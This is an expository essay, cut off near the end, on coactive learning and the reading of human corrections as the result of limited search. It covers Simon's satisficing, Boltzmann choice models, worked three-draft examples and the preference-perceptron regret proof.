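# Human corrections as the result of limited search, and what they reveal about preferences

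## Corrections, utility and limited search

Coactive learning is a model of how a computer system can learn what a person wants from their corrections to its output. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) introduced it with an example from web search. A search engine answers a query with documents in the order A, B, C, D, and the person clicks on B and D. Those clicks suggest that the order B, D, A, C would have suited this person better, and the system can learn from that. But they are poor evidence that this order is the best possible, because the person looked at only a handful of documents, and one that answered the query better may have been far down the list.

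The paper's other examples are similar. An online service recommends film A, and the customer browses the collection and rents film B. A reader corrects some sentences in a machine translation. The customer preferred film B to film A, but the collection may hold a better film that they never came across, and the corrected translation may still be some way from the best one. A system that treats corrections like these as perfect answers will learn false things about people.

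Let x be the situation, which in web search is the query, and let Y be the set of all options the system could have shown. Y is usually enormous, since even ten documents can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. The system picks one member of Y, the proposal y, and the person returns another, the correction ȳ. In web search, the person only clicks on documents, and the system constructs ȳ by moving the clicked documents to the top. Utility, U(x, y), is a number for how good option y is for this person in situation x. The learner never observes this number, only the comparison U(x, ȳ) > U(x, y), which Shivaswamy and Joachims allow to be wrong some of the time.

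Economists have long inferred people's utility from their choices in this way, a practice they call revealed preference. Paul Samuelson formalised it in 1938. According to *Simon’s bounded rationality* (Giarlotta and Petralia, 2024), Samuelson considered a person rational if a single ranking explains all their choices, so that they choose the highest-ranked item from any menu. An observer who assumes this can infer the ranking from the choices. For example, someone who chooses tea from a menu of tea, coffee and juice must rank tea above the other two.

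Machine learning inherited the practice. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes methods that learn from human demonstrations or from people's comparisons of two outputs. These methods assume that behaviour roughly maximises a hidden reward, then look for the reward that would explain it. Many recommender systems similarly assume that people engage most with the items they find most rewarding.

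The preferences we can infer from a choice depend on which options the person considered. If someone chose tea from a menu of only tea and coffee, the choice is no evidence about whether they prefer tea to juice. An experimenter can set the options, but a search engine's operator doesn't know which results the person read.

### The searched set

In 2012 Shivaswamy and Joachims put their answer to this in words: the person carries out an approximate search for the highest utility, but only over a subset of the options, which the person defines. The longer journal version, by Shivaswamy and Joachims (2015), in *Coactive Learning*, has it as an equation:

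ȳ = argmax U(x, y) over y in Ȳ

"Argmax" picks out the option for which the quantity is largest, and Ȳ is the searched set, the options that the person actually considered. The best option possible has almost the same definition:

y* = argmax U(x, y) over y in Y

Both lines use the same utility function, so in this model a person whose correction falls short of y* knows what they want but hasn't considered every option. Since Ȳ is a subset of Y, the correction can never be better than y*, and it is equally good only if the search found y* or another option with the same utility.

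Suppose a service proposes a film worth 4 to a customer. The customer looks at five others and rents the best of them, worth 7, without seeing another film in the catalogue worth 10. The rented film is the best of the six the customer considered, but a mediocre choice given the whole catalogue.

People build the searched set as they go, and Shivaswamy and Joachims mention browsing and rewording a query as tools for doing it. Someone looking for a quiet hotel might read one page of results, add "courtyard" to the query, read a second page and open two links. The model doesn't specify how large the set is or what gets into it, and the same person on a busier day would presumably end up with a smaller one. The equation has the person pick the exact best option in the searched set, while the surrounding text also allows an approximately best choice. Bounded search covers both cases.

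In this picture, the person can tell a better option from a worse one but cannot go through all of Y, while the system can search Y but does not know U. Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that, if the corrections are informative enough, the utility of the system's proposals still approaches that of the best options over many rounds.

The same situation arises when people edit text from a language model. *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback* (Tucker, Brantley et al., 2024) assumes that a user will fix some errors in a draft but not rewrite it into the best text possible, so it infers from each edit only that the new version is better than the old. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano et al., 2026) compares this with the more obvious method of training the model to imitate the edited text. Imitation makes sense if the edit is a fair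 sample of what the user wanted. If the user only partly improved the draft, imitation can teach the model to write text that is only partly improved, and it is safer to learn from the comparison between the two versions.

The idea of a searched set is much older than these systems. In 1955 Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, objected to the "economic man" of textbook theory, who knows the options and can compute which is best. Simon wanted a theory that fits the information and computing power people really have, so he distinguished the set of all alternatives from the subset that a person "considers", which is the same division as Y and Ȳ. In one of his examples, a homeowner regards $15,000 as an acceptable price, receives offers one at a time, and takes the first that exceeds it without waiting to find out whether somebody else would pay $25,000. The threshold is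 an aspiration level, and the procedure of examining options one by one and stopping at the first that is good enough is satisficing. Simon tried a similar procedure on two chess positions and examined fewer than 100 continuations in each, out of the roughly 10²⁴ that sixteen moves allow. He also let the search adapt, so that a person who has trouble finding anything satisfactory lowers the aspiration level or widens the considered set. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, credit the notion of satisficing to this paper. The phrase "bounded rationality" came a little later, and Giarlotta and Petralia trace it to Simon's writing of 1957.

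Satisficing and bounded search overlap more than their definitions suggest. An owner who holds out for $15,000 throughout has refused only lower offers, so the accepted offer is also the best one received, and the 2015 equation fits the sale exactly. The two differ when the threshold changes. After a bad month, the owner might accept $13,000 despite having turned down $14,000 in the spring, so the accepted offer would not be the best one the owner examined.

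### Why a choice falls short of the best

A correction may differ from y* because of limited search, random error or systematic bias. Learning methods have mostly focused on random error.

People slip. They click on the wrong link, or they misjudge two texts that are nearly as good as each other and would judge them the other way tomorrow. The usual model for this is Boltzmann-rational choice, which takes its name from a distribution in statistical mechanics. The probability that a person picks option y is

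P(y) = exp(β × U(x, y)) / Σ exp(β × U(x, y′)), with the sum over every y′ in Y

so better options are likelier but never certain. The parameter β sets how reliable the person is. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows without limit they always choose the best. When two options differ in utility by 1, the better one wins about 73% of the time at β = 1 and about 95% of the time at β = 3.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) used this formula to give a single account of learning from people's demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and even their switching a robot off. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) still calls it the standard model of human decision-making. The formula has a decent justification. Jeon and colleagues derive it as the distribution that assumes least (the maximum-entropy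 distribution) about a person whose choices are, on average, within a given distance of the best. Confusingly, they call such a person "satisficing", though the derivation has no threshold or stopping rule.

Despite errors of this kind, the best option still comes up most often over many choices from the same options. A systematic bias pushes choices in a particular direction, and collecting more choices does not correct it. Horter and colleagues give the example of a doctor who fixes on an early diagnosis of asthma and discounts later signs of heart failure. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add framing effects and loss aversion, and argue that noise is the wrong model for any of these biases. Adjusting β does not make the model correct either. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, a 2022 paper that simulated biased people, points out that its simulated people do not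 match the Boltzmann formula at any positive value of β.

*Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example of what happens when a learner ignores limited search. In a simulated world of squares, a person who looks at most four steps ahead walks to a reward at the bottom of the board because the better reward at the top is too far away for them to see. A learner that assumes Boltzmann-rational choice infers that the bottom reward must be nearly as good as the top one. Across the paper's simulations, using the wrong model of the person did far more damage than the differences between kinds of irrationality. Horter and colleagues use a language model to estimate how likely each human comparison is to reflect a bias, then lower β for the suspect comparisons. This makes the learner give those comparisons less weight, but it doesn't identify which options the person overlooked.

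*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the clearest case of this problem. A supermarket stocks an expensive pack of peanuts with flashy packaging and a cheap, dull-looking pack that contains more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot watching the purchase assumes the shopper saw both packs, so it infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, likes paying more and wants fewer peanuts. All three inferences are wrong, even though the shopper did nothing irrational given what they had noticed.

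These categories overlap somewhat. Flashy packaging biases attention, and the short-sighted walker on the board also failed to see something. The useful distinction is between misjudging an option and never having it in view. In principle, one could tell the errors apart by sending the shopper back to the store ten times. A slip would happen once or twice. An oversight could recur on every trip until somebody pointed out the dull pack, and a biased judgment would persist even after that.

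The Boltzmann formula, as given above, does not account for options the person never considered. It sums over all of Y and compares options on utility alone, as if the person had weighed every one and then perhaps made a mistake. In the film example, at β = 1, the formula makes the unseen film, worth 10, about twenty times as likely a choice as the film worth 7. A learner that sees the customer rent the film worth 7 will therefore shift towards utilities that give the unseen film a lower value. Lowering β weakens that conclusion, but it also treats the customer as careless about every film, including the six they compared correctly.

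A better repair would be to sum over the searched set, Ȳ. Jeon and colleagues write their formula for any set of options, so a learner that knew Ȳ could do this and keep everything else. But the learner has to guess which options the person considered, and Jeon and colleagues warn that getting this assumed set wrong can make the inference worse. Their survey contains two different guesses about corrections. When a person pushes a robot off its path, one method takes the options to be all the pushes the person could have given, while another takes them to be just the robot's original path and the improved one.

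The theory of Misra and colleagues allows for partial corrections, but it still requires that users have some chance, however small, of producing the best possible text, whatever draft they start from. This assumption fails for a user whose search never reaches that text.

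## What one correction shows about a person's preferences

Suppose a learner has seen one correction and nothing else. If the person considered every option and returned the best, the correction is at least as good as anything in the full option set:

U(x, ȳ) ≥ U(x, y′) for every y′ in Y

Call this the optimal reading. It gives one inequality for every other option, which means millions of them for a ranking of ten documents.

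If the person returned the best option they considered, the inequality covers only the searched set:

U(x, ȳ) ≥ U(x, y′) for every y′ in Ȳ

The learner doesn't know most of this set. It usually knows only that the person considered the proposal, which was in front of them, and the correction, which they returned. That leaves

U(x, ȳ) ≥ U(x, y)

and this one comparison is all that the bounded reading allows.

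A learner can infer more from a correction when it knows more about the options the person had. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that crosses a grid to reach a goal and can walk over a rug or around it. In their model, a push can change the robot's path but not its endpoint. A push away from the rug is evidence that the person wants the robot to avoid the rug, but not that they care about the goal, because every path they could have produced ends there. A full demonstration that avoids the rug and reaches the goal is evidence of both preferences, because the person could have demonstrated a path that never reached the goal.

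A satisficer's correction is also better than the proposal. Suppose the person takes the first option with a utility of at least t. They rejected the proposal, so U(x, y) < t, and they stopped at the correction, so U(x, ȳ) ≥ t. The learner can therefore conclude that the correction is better without knowing t. The argument still works if the person becomes more demanding as they search. It can fail if they become less demanding, like the homeowner who accepts $13,000 after turning down $14,000. But unlike an offer for a house, a proposal usually stays on the screen, and a person who glances back at it will notice if it was better than the correction.

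### Three drafts

A small example shows how far apart the two readings can be. A system writes a summary, and the person cares about its accuracy and its brevity. Like Shivaswamy and Joachims, assume that utility is a weighted sum of scores:

U = w₁ × accuracy + w₂ × brevity

The person's true weights are 2 for accuracy and 1 for brevity. The learner knows the scores of every draft but not these weights. The person fixes an error in the proposal and returns the result. They never think of a third draft, z, which is much more accurate but long.

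| Draft | Accuracy | Brevity | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal, y | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Correction, ȳ | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Unseen draft, z | 4 | 0 | 8 |

Under the optimal reading, the correction is at least as good as both of the other drafts:

- ȳ against y: 2w₁ + w₂ ≥ w₁ + w₂, so w₁ ≥ 0
- ȳ against z: 2w₁ + w₂ ≥ 4w₁, so w₂ ≥ 2w₁

The learner infers that brevity weighs at least twice as much as accuracy, when it really weighs half as much. No weights that satisfy these inequalities make z better than ȳ, so the learner has no reason to offer the person the best draft.

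The bounded reading gives only w₁ ≥ 0, which means that the person does not dislike accuracy. This is true but weak. The correction left brevity unchanged, so the learner can't even tell whether the person prefers short drafts to long ones. Ignoring their overall scale, the two weights amount to a direction on a plane, and the bounded reading leaves 180 of the 360 degrees open. The optimal reading leaves about 27, and the true direction is 37 degrees outside them. (Allowing for random error, as the Boltzmann formula does, would make the learner less sure of the false conclusion, but it would still lean that way.)

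What the learner should infer depends on whether the person considered z. If they had read z and still returned ȳ because they liked it better, w₂ ≥ 2w₁ would be the right inference. The learner could check this inference by showing them z. A person with weights of 2 and 1 would choose z, and the learner could then infer that w₂ ≤ 2w₁.

The example is also unusually simple because the correction changes only one score. If the person's fix had also lowered brevity by a point, giving (2, 0), the bounded reading would give w₁ ≥ w₂, which describes the trade-off but leaves open whether the person likes either quality. Physical corrections nearly always change more than one feature. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of someone who pushes a robot arm so that it carries a coffee cup closer to the table, and accidentally tilts the cup.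 In the paper's method, the robot guesses which single feature the person meant to change and learns only about that one, which helps if the person did mean to change only one.

Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, show how ambiguous a correction can be. Dragging a robot's arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table's edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture. In one of their simulations, a cup stood next to the laptop, and none of the models they trained on corrections to the arm learned that the preference was about the laptop. When they instead kept the robot's motion fixed and moved the laptop, one of the models learned roughly the right preference. The researchers made all of these corrections themselves, so we don't know whether ordinary users would think of moving the laptop.

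The bounded reading has a drawback when people's corrections are close to optimal. Misra and colleagues tested this with language models acting as users, each with a hidden list of style preferences. A "strong" user edited every draft to satisfy the whole list, while a "weak" user picked only a few items to satisfy each time. They trained one model to imitate the edited texts, which amounts to the optimal reading, and another on the comparison between draft and edit. They then measured how much a strong user edited each model's new drafts, relative to the drafts' length.

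For summaries, imitation reduced this figure from 0.95 to 0.54 with the strong user's edits, but only from 0.94 to 0.93 with the weak user's. Training on comparisons reduced it to 0.83 with the weak user's edits but raised it to 1.08 with the strong user's, which is worse than no training. The training method may be partly responsible, because models trained on comparisons often repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. The advantage of comparisons over imitation on the weak user's summaries disappeared when a different language model played the user in the test. On a second task, writing emails, comparisons beat imitation with both kinds of user.

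### When the person changes nothing

Often the person accepts the proposal as it stands. Under the optimal reading, this means the proposal is the best option in Y. If the person in the example had accepted the first draft, the learner would infer from the comparison with ȳ that w₁ ≤ 0, meaning that the person is indifferent to accuracy or even dislikes it. This inference is doubtful because the person may simply have been in a hurry.

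Under the bounded reading, acceptance means that none of the options the person considered was better. If they considered nothing else, the searched set contains only the proposal y, and the learner learns only that U(x, y) ≥ U(x, y), which is true of everyone. For a satisficer, acceptance means that the proposal reached their threshold, but the learner doesn't know how high that threshold is.

Learning methods differ a lot in how they use an accepted proposal, which Misra and colleagues call an "empty edit". A model trained to imitate edits treats the accepted draft as if the user had written it. A model that learns from comparisons learns nothing, because the two texts are identical, and a model trained to minimise editing counts the draft as a complete success. Shivaswamy and Joachims suggest discarding such cases. In the web searches they analysed, roughly a quarter of the rankings stayed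 unchanged because the person had clicked only on the top result or on nothing, which a system can easily detect.

Discarding the times when a person doesn't intervene could waste useful evidence. In *MILE*, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) describe someone teaching a household robot to load a dishwasher, who takes over only when it is about to make a mistake. They argue that when the person chooses not to take over, the robot's actions are already good enough. This is the satisficing interpretation, and it seems reasonable if the person was paying attention and could have stepped in.

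People sometimes miss errors even when they are paying attention. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to supervise a robot arm as it put coloured shapes into matching holes. Each person watched 64 placements and could take hold of the arm at any time. The researchers had planned the robot's movements in advance, so they knew which placements would fail without a correction. One group let through 11% of these failures and the other let through 3%. Those rates are low, but the participants had nothing else to do and believed they would earn more if the robot succeeded.

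Wang and colleagues report that the group that missed failures at the higher rate was supervising the less competent robot, and they advise against reading much into a missing correction when a robot is highly competent. Their numbers don't fit together, though. The less competent robot was going to fail on 48 of its 64 placements, so if people had missed 11% of those failures, about a quarter of the placements they left alone would have been failures. Wang and colleagues report 4%. The figures fit much better if the two groups' labels are swapped, so it seems safer to rely on the finding that people miss some failures than on which robot leads them to miss more.

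People can also accept a suggestion before judging it. *Reading Between the Lines* (2022) found that programmers using the code-completion tool Copilot accepted 98% of suggestions when they were putting off thinking about them, compared with 12% when they were thinking about what code to write next. Some accepted a suggestion to see it with code highlighting, and others to find out where it would lead. These programmers accepted the code in order to evaluate it, so a system that logged the click as approval would record a judgement they had not yet made.

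### The cost of editing

Making a correction takes time and effort. Let c be this cost, in the same units as utility. The person will return a correction only if it is worth the trouble, which means that

U(x, ȳ) − U(x, y) ≥ c

The learner can now infer that the correction gained at least c. In the three-draft example the gain equals w₁, so given c = 1, the learner could conclude that w₁ ≥ 1 rather than only w₁ ≥ 0. Utility has no natural unit, so this helps only if the learner can put c, the effort of editing, on the same scale. If it measures utility in minutes of the person's time, and the edit took five minutes, the extra point of accuracy was worth at least five minutes to them. If the learner has only the information that editing takes some effort, it can conclude that the correction is strictly better, but not by how much.

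The cost weakens what the learner can infer from acceptance. The person keeps the proposal whenever

U(x, y′) − U(x, y) ≤ c for every y′ in Ȳ

so the most it can conclude is that they found no option worth its cost. With c = 3, the person in the example would keep the first draft even after thinking of ȳ, because a gain of 2 doesn't justify the work. They would still switch to z, which gains 5, if it occurred to them.

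Corrections are harder to interpret when some edits take more effort than others. Suppose the person does think of z, but rewriting the draft that way would take 6 units of effort, while fixing the error takes 1. After subtracting effort, z is worth 2, the correction ȳ is worth 4 and the untouched proposal is worth 3. The person returns ȳ, even though they know z is better. Even with a complete list of the drafts they considered, the learner would be wrong to infer that ȳ is the best of them. It can still infer that they prefer ȳ to the proposal, because keeping the proposal takes no effort.

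In *Coactive Critiquing*, Teso, Dragone and Passerini (2017) used an extreme version of this to simulate people planning a holiday. Their simulated user makes the smallest change that improves the suggested trip. Even after considering all three drafts, this user would always return ȳ, because it is closer to the proposal than z is. They modelled users this way to avoid making their method look better than it is, and did not test whether real people behave like this.

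Wang and colleagues found some evidence that effort affects corrections. They measured the force people applied to the robot, and more effort went with more precise corrections in every condition, though the relationship was weak. Losey and colleagues assume a trade-off of this kind in their model, where the probability of a correction rises with the value of the new path and falls with the square of its distance from the old one. The distance penalty drops out of their estimate of what the person wants because, in their approximation, it doesn't depend on the weights they are estimating. This leaves the difference in value between the corrected path and the original, which is the comparison that the bounded reading allows.

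Korkmaz and Bıyık use the cost to learn from acceptance as well. In their model, the probability that a person takes over is

Φ(value of their own action − value they expect from the robot's action − c)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the expected gain exactly equals c, the person takes over half the time. If it exceeds c by 1, they do so about 84% of the time. The learner can therefore treat a missing correction as moderate evidence that the expected gain was small.

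In simulations with four tasks, this method matched or beat five alternatives after 15 attempts at each task. But the simulated people decided when to intervene using the same formula that the learner assumed, and the researchers tuned c so that the simulated people would intervene less than 30% of the time. The result shows that acceptance is useful evidence if people follow the formula and the learner knows c. If the learner set c too low, it would treat people's reluctance to intervene as approval.

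A correction might help measure how much the person minds the effort of making it. Ngui and colleagues suggest looking at edits that stop at the edge of what the person finds acceptable, but leave this for future research. If someone slides the laptop away from the robot's path and stops after 20 centimetres, the next centimetre was presumably not worth the effort. This gives an estimate of how much they value distance relative to the work of moving things.

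### When the comparison is wrong

The inference that U(x, ȳ) ≥ U(x, y) is cautious, but it still assumes that the person understood the proposal, judged the change correctly and had no other aim. Any of these assumptions can be wrong.

People who supervise robots often have to correct them before seeing what they were going to do. Korkmaz and Bıyık give the example of a robot arm moving quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a countertop. The person grabs the arm because they expect it to hit the jar. If the arm was about to turn, the correction shows that the person prefers the corrected movement to a collision, but that movement may be no better than the one the robot was going to make. Similarly, in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, people in one group corrected 10% of the placements that were going to succeed, and people in the other group corrected 2%.

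It can also be unclear what the person is correcting. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot as it learned three tasks. They tended to take over when the robot had recently stopped making progress, though its actions at those moments were about as good as at other times. A learner that compares the correction with the robot's action at that moment may therefore be using the wrong proposal.

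The same study has the best counterexample to the assumption that people judge their changes correctly. Its participants already knew how to operate robots remotely. The researchers trained a separate system to estimate how valuable each action was for completing the task. By this measure, the human's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, and 30.1% of the stretches under human control left the robot further from its goal.

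Some of the failures were probably clumsiness, since people were steering an arm with a hand controller while watching it on a screen. Others may reflect a different plan, because there was often more than one way to grasp an object and the system that produced the estimates had settled on one. So I would not read the failures as proof that people are wrong about what they want. But a learner receives only the resulting movement, so for learning it doesn't matter whether the person misjudged the change or fumbled it. If the comparison is right only slightly more than half the time, the learner should give a single correction very little weight.

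Finally, the person may have an aim that the learner doesn't know about. A customer who swaps a recommended thriller for a cartoon because their nephew is visiting does prefer the cartoon that evening, but it would be a mistake to apply that preference to an ordinary evening. Clinicians who edit a machine's draft may likewise be adding something they learned from the patient.

Teso and colleagues consider a traveller who would rather visit the MoMA, an art museum in New York, than Central Park, because they prefer indoor activities in winter. A learner with no feature for being indoors will attribute the choice to something else, perhaps a love of art, and recommend galleries in July. In their solution, the system asks the person for a reason when no set of weights can explain all of the corrections so far, and adds the answer as a new feature. This can't happen after a single correction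 if the two options differ in some feature the learner already has, because some set of weights will then explain the choice.

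## Proofs that a learner can improve from imperfect corrections

One correction leaves most of a person's preferences unknown, but a system in daily use receives thousands. Shivaswamy and Joachims proved that these corrections can bring the system's proposals close to the best available, assuming the improvements are large enough. If each correction gained only half as much as the one before, a person could go on correcting forever while the proposals stayed poor.

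The assumption compares what a correction gained with what there was to gain. A correction is strictly α-informative if

U(x, ȳ) − U(x, y) ≥ α × (U(x, y*) − U(x, y))

where α is greater than 0 and at most 1. In the three-draft example, the proposal was worth 3, the correction 5 and the best draft 8. The person gained 2 of a possible 5, so α = 0.4. The same α has to hold in every round, which means that a terrible proposal calls for a large improvement and a nearly perfect one for only a small improvement.

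People will sometimes fall short of this, so Shivaswamy and Joachims add a slack term, ξ, for the shortfall in each round:

U(x, ȳ) − U(x, y) ≥ α × (U(x, y*) − U(x, y)) − ξ

Suppose the person could have improved the draft by 5 but made it worse by 1. With α = 0.4 they should have gained 2, so ξ = 3. The inequality holds for any correction if ξ is large enough, so this version assumes nothing about people. Instead, ξ records how far each correction falls short, and these shortfalls weaken the theorem's guarantee for the learner. ξ could not be negative in the 2012 version, but the 2015 version allows negative values, so a round in which the person gains more than α requires can make up for one in which they gain less.

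A still weaker version requires the gain only on average over the person's possible corrections. Suppose someone finds the best draft half the time, gaining 5, and makes the proposal worse the other half, losing 1. Their average gain is 2 out of a possible 5, so their corrections are 0.4-informative in expectation even though half of them are harmful.

### The preference perceptron

The learner assumes that utility is a weighted sum of features, U(x, y) = w* · φ(x, y). Here φ(x, y) is the list of an option's feature scores, w* is the list of the person's true weights, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. In the example, φ holds accuracy and brevity, and w* = (2, 1). The algorithm, called the preference perceptron, has four steps:

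1. Start with all weights at zero, w₁ = 0.
2. In round t, propose the option y with the highest score, wₜ · φ(xₜ, y).
3. Receive the correction ȳ.
4. Add the difference between their features to the weights: wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + φ(xₜ, ȳ) − φ(xₜ, y).

If the correction is more accurate than the proposal, the weight on accuracy goes up. If the person returns the proposal unchanged, the difference is zero and the weights stay the same. The algorithm doesn't use α, which appears only in the analysis. It closely resembles the perceptron, a classifier from the 1950s, but it needs only an answer better than its proposal, whereas the standard perceptron for problems of this kind needs the right answer, y*, after each mistake.

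Let R be the length of the longest feature list (its square root of summed squares, written ‖φ‖) and ‖w*‖ the length of the true weights. After T rounds, the theorem gives

average regret ≤ Σξ/(αT) + 2R‖w*‖/(α√T)

The proof is short. Write dₜ for the difference that the learner adds in round t. Squaring the length of the new weights gives

‖wₜ₊₁‖² = ‖wₜ‖² + 2wₜ · dₜ + ‖dₜ‖²

The middle term is never positive, because the system chose the proposal for having the highest score, so the correction cannot have scored higher. The last term is at most (2R)², because neither feature list is longer than R. Each round therefore adds at most 4R² to the squared length, and after T rounds

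‖w_T₊₁‖ ≤ 2R√T

Now compare the learned weights with the true ones. Since the learned weights are just the sum of all the differences,

w* · w_T₊₁ = Σ w* · dₜ = Σ (U(xₜ, ȳ) − U(xₜ, y))

which is the total utility that the person's corrections have gained. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so this total gain is at most 2R‖w*‖√T. By the definition of slack, the total gain is also at least α times the total regret, minus Σξ. Putting the two together and dividing by αT gives the theorem.

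Under the learner's current weights, a correction never scores higher than the learner's own choice. Successive updates therefore partly cancel, and the length of the weight vector grows no faster than √T over T rounds. This limits the person's total gain from the corrections to the same rate, so the average gain per round must shrink. Apart from slack, the average loss is at most 1/α times the average gain, so it must shrink too.

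The proof does not depend on the number of options or require any situation to occur twice. It also works when corrections are α-informative only in expectation, though it then bounds the expected regret. If the system updates its weights only every k rounds, as a busy search engine might, the second term grows by a factor of √k. But the proof requires that the system can find the highest-scoring option in Y and that the person's utility is a weighted sum of features the system has.

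Unlike the second term, the first need not shrink. If the person falls short by 0.1 on average and α is also 0.1, the theorem allows an average loss of 1 for as long as the system runs.

No algorithm can improve on the √T dependence in general. To show this, Shivaswamy and Joachims give the learner a sequence of T situations, each involving a feature that appears in no other. Each situation has two options, which score +1 and −1 on its feature. Earlier rounds give no information about which is better, so whichever option the learner proposes, some set of true weights makes the other better. Each weight has size 1/√T, so ‖w*‖ = 1. The learner then loses 2/√T in every round, even though the person returns the best option each time. With R = 1 and α = 1, the theorem's upper bound is also 2/√T.

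The construction sets α to 1 throughout, so it doesn't show that the factor of 1/α is unavoidable. The 2015 version claims only that the dependence on T is tight. The construction also requires as many features as there are rounds. For certain loss functions, a more complicated algorithm in the same paper achieves regret of order log(T)/T, which falls much faster, but its bound grows in proportion to the number of features.

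### What the bound means for three drafts

In the three-draft example, the longest feature list belongs to the unseen draft z, with an accuracy of 4 and a brevity of 0, so R = 4. The true weights have length √5. With α = 0.4 and no slack, the bound is

2 × 4 × √5 / (0.4 × √T) ≈ 44.7/√T

The largest possible loss is 5, from proposing a draft worth 3 when one worth 8 exists. So the bound is uninformative until T exceeds 80, and it takes 8,000 rounds to guarantee an average loss of at most 0.5.

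After 100 rounds of the same task, the learner's average loss is 0.05, much lower than the bound of about 4.5. The weights all start at zero, so the drafts tie. Suppose the system shows the first draft. The person fixes the error, and the update is (2, 1) − (1, 1) = (1, 0). The first draft now scores 1, the correction scores 2, and the unseen draft, z, scores 4. In the second round the system therefore proposes z, which the person had never thought of and the optimal reading would have ruled out.

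Much of the difference comes from one pessimistic step in the proof, which allows each correction to change the features by as much as 2R. Here 2R is 8, but this correction changed the features by only 1. Using 1 instead of 8 reduces the bound to about 5.6/√T, which is informative from the second round.

### Good proposals without the right weights

The learner in the example stops making mistakes after one correction, but its weights are (1, 0) and the person's are (2, 1), so it has learned nothing about brevity. Since nobody can improve on z, the learner will receive no more corrections and its weights will never change. Any weights with w₁ above zero and w₂ below 2w₁ would lead to the same proposal, including (1, −5), which would describe a person who strongly prefers long drafts.

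Low regret means that the learner's proposals are good, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the learned weights approach w*, so the learner may not have recovered the utility function. A company would therefore be wrong to treat the weights (1, 0) as a fact about its customer and drop its length limit because this customer "doesn't care about brevity".

The error can also appear later in the same system. Suppose a second kind of task has two possible drafts, one scoring (2, 0) on accuracy and brevity and the other (1, 3), which are worth 4 and 5 to the person. With weights of (1, 0), the system proposes the first, the person returns the second, and the weights become (0, 3). On the original task, z now scores 0 and the other two drafts tie at 3, so the system no longer chooses z, the right answer it had before. The theorem allows this because it bounds only the average.

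If the tie goes to the original proposal, the person makes the same fix as last time and the weights become (1, 3). The next time this task arises, the system proposes the person's own earlier correction, ȳ, worth 5. What happens then depends on whether the person finds z. If they do, the weights become (3, 2), which give the best proposal on both tasks. (Those weights are still wrong, since they make accuracy one and a half times as important as brevity, when it is really twice as important.)

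### When the search finds nothing better

If the person doesn't find z, they accept ȳ and the system doesn't update its weights. On the second task the system now proposes the best draft, so there is nothing to correct either. The weights therefore stay at (1, 3) indefinitely, and the system has a regret of 3 every time the first task comes up. If that is half the time, the average regret settles at 1.5.

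This doesn't contradict the theorem. When the person accepts a proposal with a loss of L, the gain is zero, so the slack has to be αL. The bound divides the slack by α, so the slack term equals the whole loss, whatever the value of α. The theorem then guarantees only that the average loss is no more than the losses in the stalled rounds, averaged over all rounds, plus a term that shrinks. This is a meaningful guarantee only for the rounds in which the person found something better.

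The first correction in the example was 0.4-informative, but the next one may not be. For strict α-informativeness to continue, someone shown a draft worth 5 has to find z, the only draft worth more. The assumption requires people to improve every proposal that isn't already the best, including proposals better than anything they would have come up with themselves. I think this is the hardest part of the theory to believe, and it gets harder to believe as the system improves, because a person whose search never turns up a draft worth more than 5 can't improve a proposal worth 6.

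The learner can still do better than 5. The perceptron reached z, worth 8, from a correction worth 5, because accuracy was a feature of both drafts. But if it generalises badly and proposes something mediocre that the person can't improve, it has no way to detect the mistake.

The effort of editing causes a milder version of the same problem. Suppose the person can always recover a fraction α of the possible gain, but edits only when the improvement is worth at least c. They will then accept any proposal whose loss is below c/α, and each such round adds less than c to the slack. The upper bound on average regret therefore approaches c/α instead of zero. With c = 1 and α = 0.4, the system could keep losing up to 2.5 per round.

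Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa (2021), in *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback*, found that corrections became less frequent in this way in a simulation. A small robotic car had to follow a path through a house, choosing among 64 short trajectories at each step, and a program acting as the teacher corrected it only when the car's loss was above a threshold. When the teacher was meant to keep the car away from stairs and chairs, corrections became less frequent while the reported loss was still around 20. (The threshold was 1, so the two numbers are presumably on different scales.) Across thresholds from 0 to 1, lower thresholds produced lower losses and more corrections. At the higher thresholds, the car followed the path without avoiding the stairs and chairs.

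These teachers knew the best action and chose to tolerate a worse one, so the experiment is about patience rather than limited search. The effect on the learner is the same, because the corrections stop in both cases.

### Local improvements

One response is to stop requiring the globally best solution. *Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving* (Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli, 2014) considers problems such as planning a delivery route, where even a computer that knew the exact costs might be unable to find the best answer. The expert makes a series of small changes to the proposed route, such as removing two links and reconnecting the pieces. Each change must gain at least a fixed amount of utility, κ, and the expert stops when no change gains that much. The system's proposals are also only locally optimal, meaning that no single change of this kind would improve them according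 to the system's current weights.

They then measure the expert's effort, C, which is the number of changes made, in place of regret. The proof is nearly the same as before. Since C changes gain at least κC, the total effort over T rounds is at most 2R‖w*‖√T/κ, and so

average effort ≤ 2R‖w*‖/(κ√T)

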